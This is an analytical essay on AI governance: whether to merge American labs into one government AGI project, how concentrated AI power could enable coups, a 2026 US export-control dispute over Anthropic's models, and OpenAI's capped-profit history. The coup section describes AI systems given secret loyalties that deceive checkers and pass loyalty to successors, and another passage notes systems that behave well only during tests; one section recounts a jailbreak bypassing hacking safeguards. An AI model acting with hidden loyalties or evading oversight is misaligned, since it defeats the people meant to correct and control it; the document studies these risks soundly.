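Hassabis told Abram that he and his colleagues had expected AI to need one to three more breakthroughs before it could handle language and abstract ideas. They were wrong, and ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it, according to Financial Express. If the best scientists of 2015 had settled on a single programme, they might have spent little on language models and delayed their development. Some people would consider that delay a benefit, but a merged laboratory could make the same kind of mistake by backing the wrong method of keeping AI under control, with nobody outside trying another.

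CERN has a partial remedy. Two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, built different detectors for the same collider and analysed their data separately, and in 2012 both found the Higgs boson. A joint AI project could likewise pay rival teams to design systems and look for faults in each other's work. The teams would still share a budget and management, just as ATLAS and CMS shared a collider, so this arrangement would catch one team's errors more reliably than an error in the overall plan.

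A laboratory with a legal monopoly would also concentrate power, and the sponsors' votes would be the main check on it. CERN's rule of one vote per country would restrain the largest member far better than Intelsat's weighted votes did. But the United States would be unlikely to accept that rule, because it would be contributing most of the leading laboratories and could be outvoted by countries that had contributed none.

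## A single American project under the government

If the United States owned the project alone, no other country could outvote it. Most of the leading laboratories are American, so the US government could merge them without negotiating a treaty. Supporters and critics usually call the idea a Manhattan Project for AI.

### The case for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single government project in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people supported the idea. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected something like the government's relationship with Boeing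 or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture with the laboratories and the cloud companies, rather than outright nationalisation.

Much of his argument is about who should have authority over superintelligence. He expects it to be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first, and democracies have decided that elected governments should command their armed forces. A chief executive with sole control of it might be able to overthrow the government. The American government answers to courts, Congress and a constitution, and its generals are supposed to refuse illegal orders. The AI laboratories' own governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", he writes, presumably referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. He also points out that letting private companies have nuclear weapons is not how the government's are kept in check.

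Security is a more practical reason. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably could not protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states without government help. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. If that is even partly true, the laboratories urgently need help, though the government could provide it without merging them.

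One project could also use every available chip and the best researchers from every laboratory, which might produce the healthy lead over China that Aschenbrenner wants. Competing laboratories could use such a lead for safety only if they all agreed to. Aschenbrenner also doubts that regulation could keep up once AI was rapidly improving itself. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because safety tests were ambiguous, just as they receive intelligence that China may have stolen the model. He is not confident that a government project would handle this well, but he expects start-ups to do worse.

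He would share some of the benefits. Close allies would join under something like the Quebec Agreement, which is an unfortunate model given how little it protected Britain. Other countries would give up building their own superintelligence in return for access to its peaceful uses and a promise that nobody would use it to attack them. At home, he expects the companies to develop civilian products privately once the most dangerous period is over, as Boeing built the 707 airliner after its military bombers. He does not propose a public stake in those products, so taxpayers could pay for the most expensive stage and shareholders could keep most of the later profit.

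In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its first recommendation. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give the project a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before anyone else's.

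Neither measure would merge any companies. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The government might therefore pay several laboratories to compete with each other as well as with China. The recommendation also includes no safety conditions on the funding and no government share of the profits.

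### Racing at home and racing with China

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh one Western project against several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They assume that a single project would in practice be American, and that the government would create it by merging the laboratories or closing all but the leading one.

A merger would leave the American laboratories with no domestic rivals, which is its main appeal to anyone persuaded by the race models. But Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project might still race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies down without a merger.

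Competition can also make AI safer. Rival companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They also have a reason to build safer products, if customers want them and can tell the difference. Customers soon notice an assistant that deletes their files, but they cannot see poor security around an unreleased model or tell that a system behaves well only during tests. Competition therefore probably improves everyday reliability more than it reduces the risk of catastrophe. However, a single project would lose the scrutiny of rivals, which does not depend on customers.

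A single project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States is 12 months from AGI and China is 18 months away. If pooling American chips cuts the American time to 8 months, the lead grows from 6 months to 10, and the project can pause longer for safety without falling behind. But if China pools its own chips in response and cuts its time to 12 months, the lead shrinks to 4. Hadshar and Davidson think China might well centralise faster and more efficiently than the United States.

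They also list reasons why the American project might be slower than its pooled chips suggest. A large government project would probably be bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams would try fewer ideas. China might interfere, for instance by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. If Congress had funded the project to beat China, the project's leaders would find it hard to justify a pause, even with a comfortable lead.

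### Keeping the models secure

A single project would have fewer security systems for a spy to break into. It would also have more money for security than any one company, and closer access to the government's expertise. But it would be the obvious target, so foreign governments might attack it earlier and harder. If it were very large, its many employees and buildings would give them more ways in. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could protect several companies almost as well, by lending them its expertise or setting strict standards. Companies would have a strong incentive to meet those standards if AGI were as valuable as they expected.

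Some critics replied that a group of laboratories is only as secure as its weakest member. For example, if a spy has a 20% chance of stealing a similar model from each of three laboratories, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 49%. A single project would then be safer even if its fame doubled the chance of theft to 40%. The advantage is smaller if the three laboratories share weaknesses, because a spy who fails at one is then likely to fail at the others.

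Another critic thought projects should be compared at the same level of AI capability rather than on the same date. If pooling chips brings AGI sooner, the people guarding it have less time to prepare, which counts against a merger.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that one project would be more likely to keep its models from terrorists and small states than from China, which would have the means and a strong motive to steal them. This is plausible, and the original Manhattan Project failed in the same way when Stalin's spies infiltrated it.

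### Concentrating power

Hadshar and Davidson are fairly sure that a single project would concentrate power, but much less sure by how much. The project would have more resources than any single company has now, and no competitors trying to win customers by guaranteeing that their AI served its users instead of its makers.

People outside the project would probably get less use out of AI, since a monopoly can charge more and make customers wait. Hadshar and Davidson also worry that by the time AI can do most skilled work, people without good access to it will have less money and much less influence over their own lives.

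The project would also be closer to the White House than several companies could be. The president and the rest of the government have limited attention, so if there were several companies, each would keep some independence.

All this matters less if one company is going to pull far ahead anyway. Good design could also help. For example, the project could train a basic model, test its safety, and then license many private companies to adapt and sell it. Customers would then have a choice of suppliers, although every supplier would depend on the same source. Congress could also forbid the project to lobby, buy political advertising or invest in the media. But officials could later withdraw the companies' licences or relax the rules, whereas no company can abolish its competitors by changing a policy. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would reliably hold such a project to its limits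 once it had enormous power.

### Their verdict, and the replies

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good. They expect it to concentrate power to an extreme degree, and they doubt the benefits would make up for this. China would probably speed up and try harder to steal the models, and regulation could deal with much of the racing between American companies.

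They stress how uncertain this is: "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be." They would change their minds if it turned out that only a single project could be secure enough, that regulation failed to restrain competing companies, or that China had too few chips to respond.

Hadshar and Davidson's estimate of the risk from AI itself matters even more. A project's leaders can abuse their AI only if it obeys them. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals below 10%, and acknowledge they have not worked out how this danger compares with that of concentrated power. Someone who puts the chance at 50% should probably care more about whether anyone can pause AI development, and might accept a good deal of concentrated power to make a pause possible.

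One critic compares each project to a draw from an urn that contains some disastrous AIs. If each project has a 5% chance of producing one, five independent projects have a 23% chance of producing at least one. This is a serious argument for fewer projects, but the 23% figure is probably too high, because laboratories that use similar methods will tend to succeed or fail together. The argument also depends on well-behaved AIs from other laboratories being unable to contain a disastrous one. And a single project's risk is 5% only if it is as careful as the others would have been.

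Several critics doubt that a single government project would manage the dangers well. A president could appoint somebody who did not take them seriously, and no other American laboratory would be left to do better. Aschenbrenner calls the competence of the project perhaps the most important open question, but says little about how to prevent such an appointment. Hadshar and Davidson would rather improve whichever arrangement the country ends up with than push for one project or for several, because they think the quality of the arrangement matters more than the choice between them. That seems right, but it does little to help a government decide whether to merge the laboratories.

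### How one project could help somebody seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain in more detail how concentrated power could end in dictatorship. (Two of the three also wrote the earlier analysis, so this is a development of the same view and not independent support for it.)

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. A plotter would not have to replace the whole army, because a few units can be enough if the rest don't intervene. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

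Aschenbrenner trusts the government with superintelligence partly because generals refuse illegal orders. Robots might obey such orders, which weakens his main argument. Davidson and colleagues imagine armed forces that buy robot soldiers in a hurry during an international crisis. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The head of state then has an army that might carry out a coup, even though nobody planned one.

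The leader of an AI project could also build in a secret loyalty, so that the AI appears to serve its users but really works for somebody else. The leader would first replace the human researchers with AI systems that obey only him, then tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to its successor, until the armed forces bought one of the models.

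This would have been very difficult in early 2025. Researchers had trained models to hide their intentions, but the deception was crude and easy to detect, and producing it took a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. This becomes easier once AI does most of the research, because fewer people are around to notice. Detection methods may improve too, and nobody knows whether they will improve faster than the methods of deception.

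Access to the best models would be an advantage even without robot soldiers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a human expert. The range is wide because estimates of the human brain's computing power differ by a factor of ten thousand. A leader with exclusive access to the best systems could use them for political strategy, hacking or weapons design.

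His lead over everyone else might also grow quickly. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that AI software would make three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. A four-month lead would then be as large as the gap between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, and ChatGPT.

A single project makes it easier to give AI systems secret loyalties. Nobody outside the project would understand its systems well enough to check them for such loyalties. The project's own AI could do the checking, but it might be disloyal too. No competitor would push the project to release its best models, and every part of the government would depend on the same supplier. If several developers were about equally advanced, the government could use one company's models to monitor another's.

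Several projects would also have several leaders, any of whom might be tempted to misuse their AI. Davidson and colleagues worry about company executives too, who have great authority over their staff and no general duty to disclose what their unreleased models can do. A closely supervised government project would probably be safer than one dominant, unsupervised company. But if there were several similar projects, each leader would face rivals with comparable AI, which would be a considerable deterrent.

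Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single project unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. If the government created one anyway, they would have Congress, the courts and ideally allied governments oversee it. Congress might have to approve the most senior appointments, and outside auditors would use the same models as the project's leaders. Aschenbrenner similarly suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. Either plan would be a big improvement on the original Manhattan Project, which Congress knew almost nothing about.

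They also recommend that the armed forces buy AI from several independent developers, which would be impossible if only one remained. They acknowledge that a leader trying to seize power might remove many of the safeguards, but might never consider trying without the opportunity. No AI-enabled coup has ever happened, so the argument depends entirely on predictions of how people and future systems would behave. It is still a good reason to decide before a project starts who will supervise it, because supervisors may have little power to enforce their demands afterwards.

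### What AI experts expect

A survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries gives some idea of how widely people in the field share these worries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

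The experts rated only the risks they knew about. About 80 were qualified to rate the concentration of power, and 66 to rate inequality and worse employment. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy around the world.

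Experts who estimated the risk gave the concentration of power, on average, an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. With practical and affordable measures, the average fell to 11%, the same as for inequality and unemployment with such measures. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from a list of 24 risks, 23.5% included the concentration of power, a higher share than for any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks.

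The experts' figure for competition between developers fell much further, from about 17% to 7%. They apparently thought ordinary policy could do more about racing than about concentrated power. This fits Hadshar and Davidson's view that the government should regulate competing laboratories instead of merging them, but the support is modest because the two groups of raters were not identical and each expert had to guess what the practical measures would be.

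Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether one project would be better than several. Their category covers any group that gains too much power or an unfair share of the benefits, including a few rich companies as well as a government monopoly. The 18% also includes outcomes much less severe than a dictatorship, since a loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output, counts as catastrophic. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than forecasters with good track records.

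### Steering companies without replacing them

If Aschenbrenner is right that a national project is inevitable, many of these arguments are irrelevant. He concludes that the government should start early, while it still has time to improve security and build a working organisation. Hadshar and Davidson agree that an early start would be better if a merger were certain, but they do not think one is. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two companies can split the revenue equally and both make a profit. The government could also stop the leader from getting too far ahead, for example by requiring it to sell models to its rivals that were trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one.

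Governments have often relied on technologies they did not control. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives the example of electricity, which every modern army needs but which private companies mostly developed and sold, with the government as a customer. The comparison works well if AI is mainly an input that thousands of businesses combine with their own tools and knowledge, but less well for a model that can break into an enemy's computers on its own, because such a model is already close to being a weapon.

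Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, would accept a large national programme but want it to resemble the Apollo moon programme. Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. He and Chessen note that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of American output a year, which would be about $100 billion today. But Apollo was public and under civilian leadership, and its inventions spread through the economy. They fear that a secret military project would make people distrust AI, as the bomb made many distrust nuclear power. It would also draw the United States into a contest of giant construction projects, at which China excels, and China is already adding electricity generation five times as fast as the United States.

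Chessen and Martell's programme would help small businesses adopt AI, pay for its use in schools and hospitals, and support research that companies neglect, so it would spread the benefits more widely than the commission's plan. It would do less to prevent theft, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a government project. Chessen and Martell want the government to help protect the most expensive models, but they expect attempts to keep knowledge about AGI secret to fail. They also leave open who would control an AGI once it was built. The Apollo programme was also a race, though mostly for prestige.

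By December 2026 the United States had done much less than Aschenbrenner or the commission wanted. President Trump's executive order of November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, compared the new programme to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". Under the programme, the Department of Energy connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI systems to speed up research. Private companies contribute technology, but they still build and own the frontier models.

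The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments on AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies keep their models and profits and still compete with each other.

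In October Trump also set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. This brings the laboratories somewhat closer to the White House, one of the ways Hadshar and Davidson expected a merger to concentrate power, but the laboratories still compete with each other. Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, so a government takeover does not look close. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until 2028, though, and he expected Washington to change its mind suddenly, as it did over Covid in March 2020.

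## June 2026: US export controls on Anthropic's models

A government can decide who may use an AI company's products without owning the company. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and by that night no customer anywhere could use them.

### Choosing who could use Mythos

Anthropic thought its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to sell to everyone. On 7 April, it gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them (Nolan, 2026). About 50 organisations joined at first. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

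Outsiders gained something too, since a repair to widely used software protects everyone who runs it. But a foreign bank with its own software had to wait. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the partners had a head start.

In April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic denied any shortage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration was also seeking wider access for itself that month.

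Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before the next models came out.

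### Eighteen days

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, quickly found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable that got round some of these safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it. The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models.

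According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei refused to do either and that the government then acted "reluctantly". The source close to Anthropic instead described a 90-minute deadline with no earlier warning. Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic did consider the flaw minor.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued the order at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

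| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with others still waiting |

Lutnick's letter of 26 June also let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter made no exemption for Fable 5. Those employees apparently still needed a licence to use Fable 5, the safer of the two models, until Lutnick lifted the controls on both on 30 June.

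By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also rejects more coding requests that are harmless, so the product customers got back was slightly less useful. The government came out of the dispute with better access than it had before. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to powerful new models, staff to help test them, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

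### Who lost what

The order was aimed only at foreigners, but American users lost as much as foreigners did. Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". That figure presumably includes everyone who could have used it, since it had been on sale for three days. Users could still use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. Security teams had more reason to complain. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the order deprived defenders of their strongest tools, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

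Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to the company's best models. Lawful permanent residents did not count as foreign, but people on temporary visas did. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

US allies got no special treatment. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), but British users lost the model along with everyone else. Britain got no exemption, and accounts conflict on whether it asked for one. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reported that Keir Starmer's government did ask and that Washington gave the request "zero chance". Starmer's spokesman denied that any such request was made,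 according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*.

Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion, had filed days earlier to sell shares to the public. Investors seem to have expected a short dispute. An economist quoted by DW said a prediction market gave an 85% chance of an announced share sale before November, about the same as the week before.

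### Was it legal?

Export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If a company shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its California office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to France. The Commerce Department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

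Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for an order that applies to all foreigners.

The harder legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer receives the model's answers but never its weights. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

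The government might reply that a customer who collects enough answers can train a rival model on them, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Engineers can sometimes do that, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover the version they work from. The comparison is fairly persuasive, though distillation may be much easier.

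On 18 June two House Democrats and two House Republicans wrote to Lutnick asking for his evidence and his criteria for restoring access (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which probably left a court with little to decide. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, so even a doubtful order could keep its models off the market for as long as the government wanted.

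### Buying, chips and quiet requests

The government can also influence who benefits from AI through its purchasing, and it had already used that power against Anthropic. The company wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using the models on government contracts (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Procurement rules can hurt a developer and decide which AI the military gets, but they do not stop foreign companies from buying the developer's models.

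Control of chips restricts other countries more than control of models does, because they need chips to build or run a substitute. DW cites the German economist Clemens Fuest, who puts the American share of the world's AI infrastructure at 75%, China's at 15% and Europe's at less than 5%.

Officials can also ask a company to limit access without issuing an order. On 26 June, at the government's request, another American developer released its new models first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The developer called this a short-term step. Such requests may matter more than formal orders, since a company that has watched Anthropic lose its best products for 18 days has a good reason to agree. A foreign customer left out of the partner group would also have no order to challenge in court.

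### The case for the restrictions

The government's best evidence concerned Mythos. General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, said it had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, as quoted by Miotti in Persuasion. This was presumably a test. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in April that the preview version was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

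A model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for thieves, and the seller often cannot tell these customers apart. Nearly all buyers may be harmless, but a few, possibly including foreign intelligence services, could do damage far greater than what the seller earns from them. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes officials' worries that China could use Mythos against the United States or copy it by distillation. If those worries are justified, a government that left all decisions about customers to the company would be neglecting its job.

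Anthropic itself had made much of this argument. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed to release such abilities to the public. It released Fable a week later. An official who read both announcements could reasonably ask what had changed in between. Perhaps the team had just finished the safeguards, since the company had doubled the number of people working on them and testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them.

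The case for withdrawing Fable over this jailbreak is much weaker. By Anthropic's account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Amazon's researchers got Fable to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

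Nationality was also a poor guide to which users were dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept access to Fable while a British hospital lost it.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The two sides therefore disagreed more about the evidence and procedure the government should need than about whether it should have this power. The executive order Trump had signed on 2 June offered no such procedure, since it set up voluntary cooperation and explicitly ruled out mandatory licences.

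### What other countries did

Some governments tried to negotiate. At the G7 summit on 17 June, President Macron led talks on supplying the best models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for "broad and inclusive" access. Lutnick adopted the phrase "trusted partners" nine days later, but the organisations that regained Mythos 5 were American.

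Others talked about building their own models. Macron said that Europeans would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option". Earlier in June, the European Union had launched a programme to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, so the order strengthened an existing policy more than it created a new one. Money is a problem, since Anthropic had raised $65 billion in its latest funding round alone, nearly three times the €20 billion in the EU's plan for AI gigafactories.

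Chinese models that anyone can download are a cheaper back-up. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that these models would be attractive for some uses, but that no country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the US government hesitate.

That may be true of a single order, but the harm to the United States could build up slowly. Kerry (2026) notes in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the administration has been trying to persuade other countries to adopt American AI. Every customer who now pays for a second supplier makes that effort a little less successful.

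### If the gap were wider

Eighteen days is too short to measure what a country loses without the best AI, particularly when comparable products such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. If the order had covered every American developer, including OpenAI, foreigners would have had only Chinese models, which Hassabis had judged in January to be about six months behind, and whatever they could build themselves. If the American lead were several years, such an order would do far more harm, and foreign customers would have much less to threaten in return.

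The quick reversal is also weak evidence that a future ban would be short. This ban hurt Americans because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. If AI companies start checking nationality, a government could exclude only foreigners and would face far fewer complaints at home. Identity checks are a sensible way to keep dangerous models from criminals, but they would also make a long ban on foreigners easier to maintain.

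The June order did not test whether the United States would withhold AI to gain an economic advantage or extract concessions from allies, since the stated reason was security. It also did not test the allies' strongest leverage, the chipmaking equipment that MacAskill thinks would give them bargaining power. The allies complained and made plans, but apparently none threatened to withhold that equipment. They might act differently if they expected to lose access to AI for years.

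Access to Mythos remained selective after the controls ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, although similar American organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some people in Britain suspected that the company was aligning itself with the Trump administration, and Anthropic gave no public explanation at the time. By November, organisations could apply for access to the next version, Mythos 5.2, through Anthropic's vetting programmes.

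Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that only the US government would be able to review the most advanced models. The US administration had also declined to publish its AI security framework. A country in Britain's position might keep buying American models but have to rely on US assurances that they were safe.

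## OpenAI and Anthropic: companies that promised to share the gains

In June 2026 the US government decided who could use Anthropic's best models, but it left the company's profits alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised that people who own no shares in them will gain from their success, and both have had to persuade investors to put in enormous sums.

A promise to share the gains is easy to break, because most of the people who would benefit have never heard of it, have paid nothing for it and could not sue over it. The promise is worth much more if someone else can enforce it. OpenAI has the longest record to judge by.

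### OpenAI's charity, its Charter and its cap

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders, among them Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Elon Musk, announced that it would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A non-profit has no shareholders, so any surplus has to go to its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can take it to court if the money goes elsewhere. But donors to a non-profit cannot get a return on their money. OpenAI's backers announced commitments of $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations.

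In April 2018 the OpenAI Charter added promises about control. OpenAI committed to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger for this might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

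In the race models, this is a promise of low enmity, and a leader who believed it could be more careful. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival shared its values, how careful the rival was and how close it was to building AGI. The Charter also assumes that one project will be visibly ahead, so it gives little guidance if three laboratories are nearly level and each considers itself the most responsible.

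By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power. In March it set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could pay investors and employees a limited return. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later ones. The non-profit would get everything above the limits. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

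Limiting investors' returns to 100 times what they put in would have almost no effect at an ordinary company. The limit mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world, in which case most of any further gains would go to a charity.

### How OpenAI dropped the cap

In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave in, as Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, recounts. The board controlled the company in law, but the employees could have taken most of its value with them. (If AI ever does most of the research, employees will have much less of this power, which could help a responsible board or an irresponsible chief executive.)

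A year later OpenAI proposed that its commercial arm should run itself, leaving the non-profit with shares and charitable work. Civic groups objected, and the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, took an interest. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, but that the cap would still go. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when there might be one dominant AGI project, but not in a world of many good AGI companies, and that OpenAI would adopt "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

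OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake then worth some $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation said it would first spend $25 billion on health research and on protecting society from AI risks.

Whether the public gained from the exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the old caps would have limited investors and employees to a combined $1 trillion. If OpenAI pays out $10 trillion, the non-profit gets $2.6 trillion from its 26% of the shares, instead of the $9 trillion it would have received under the caps. If OpenAI pays out only $1 trillion, the non-profit gets $260 billion instead of nothing. The new arrangement is better for the non-profit if the total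 payout is below about $1.35 trillion and worse if it is above that.

So the foundation gave up its claim to profits above the cap, which would have paid out only if OpenAI was extremely successful, for a 26% stake that has value even if the company's success is ordinary. A cautious charity might well accept that trade, but the cap was meant for extreme success. The foundation kept a little of the old protection, because it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, though OpenAI did not say how many. Each time the company issues new shares, the 26% shrinks unless the foundation gets some of them.

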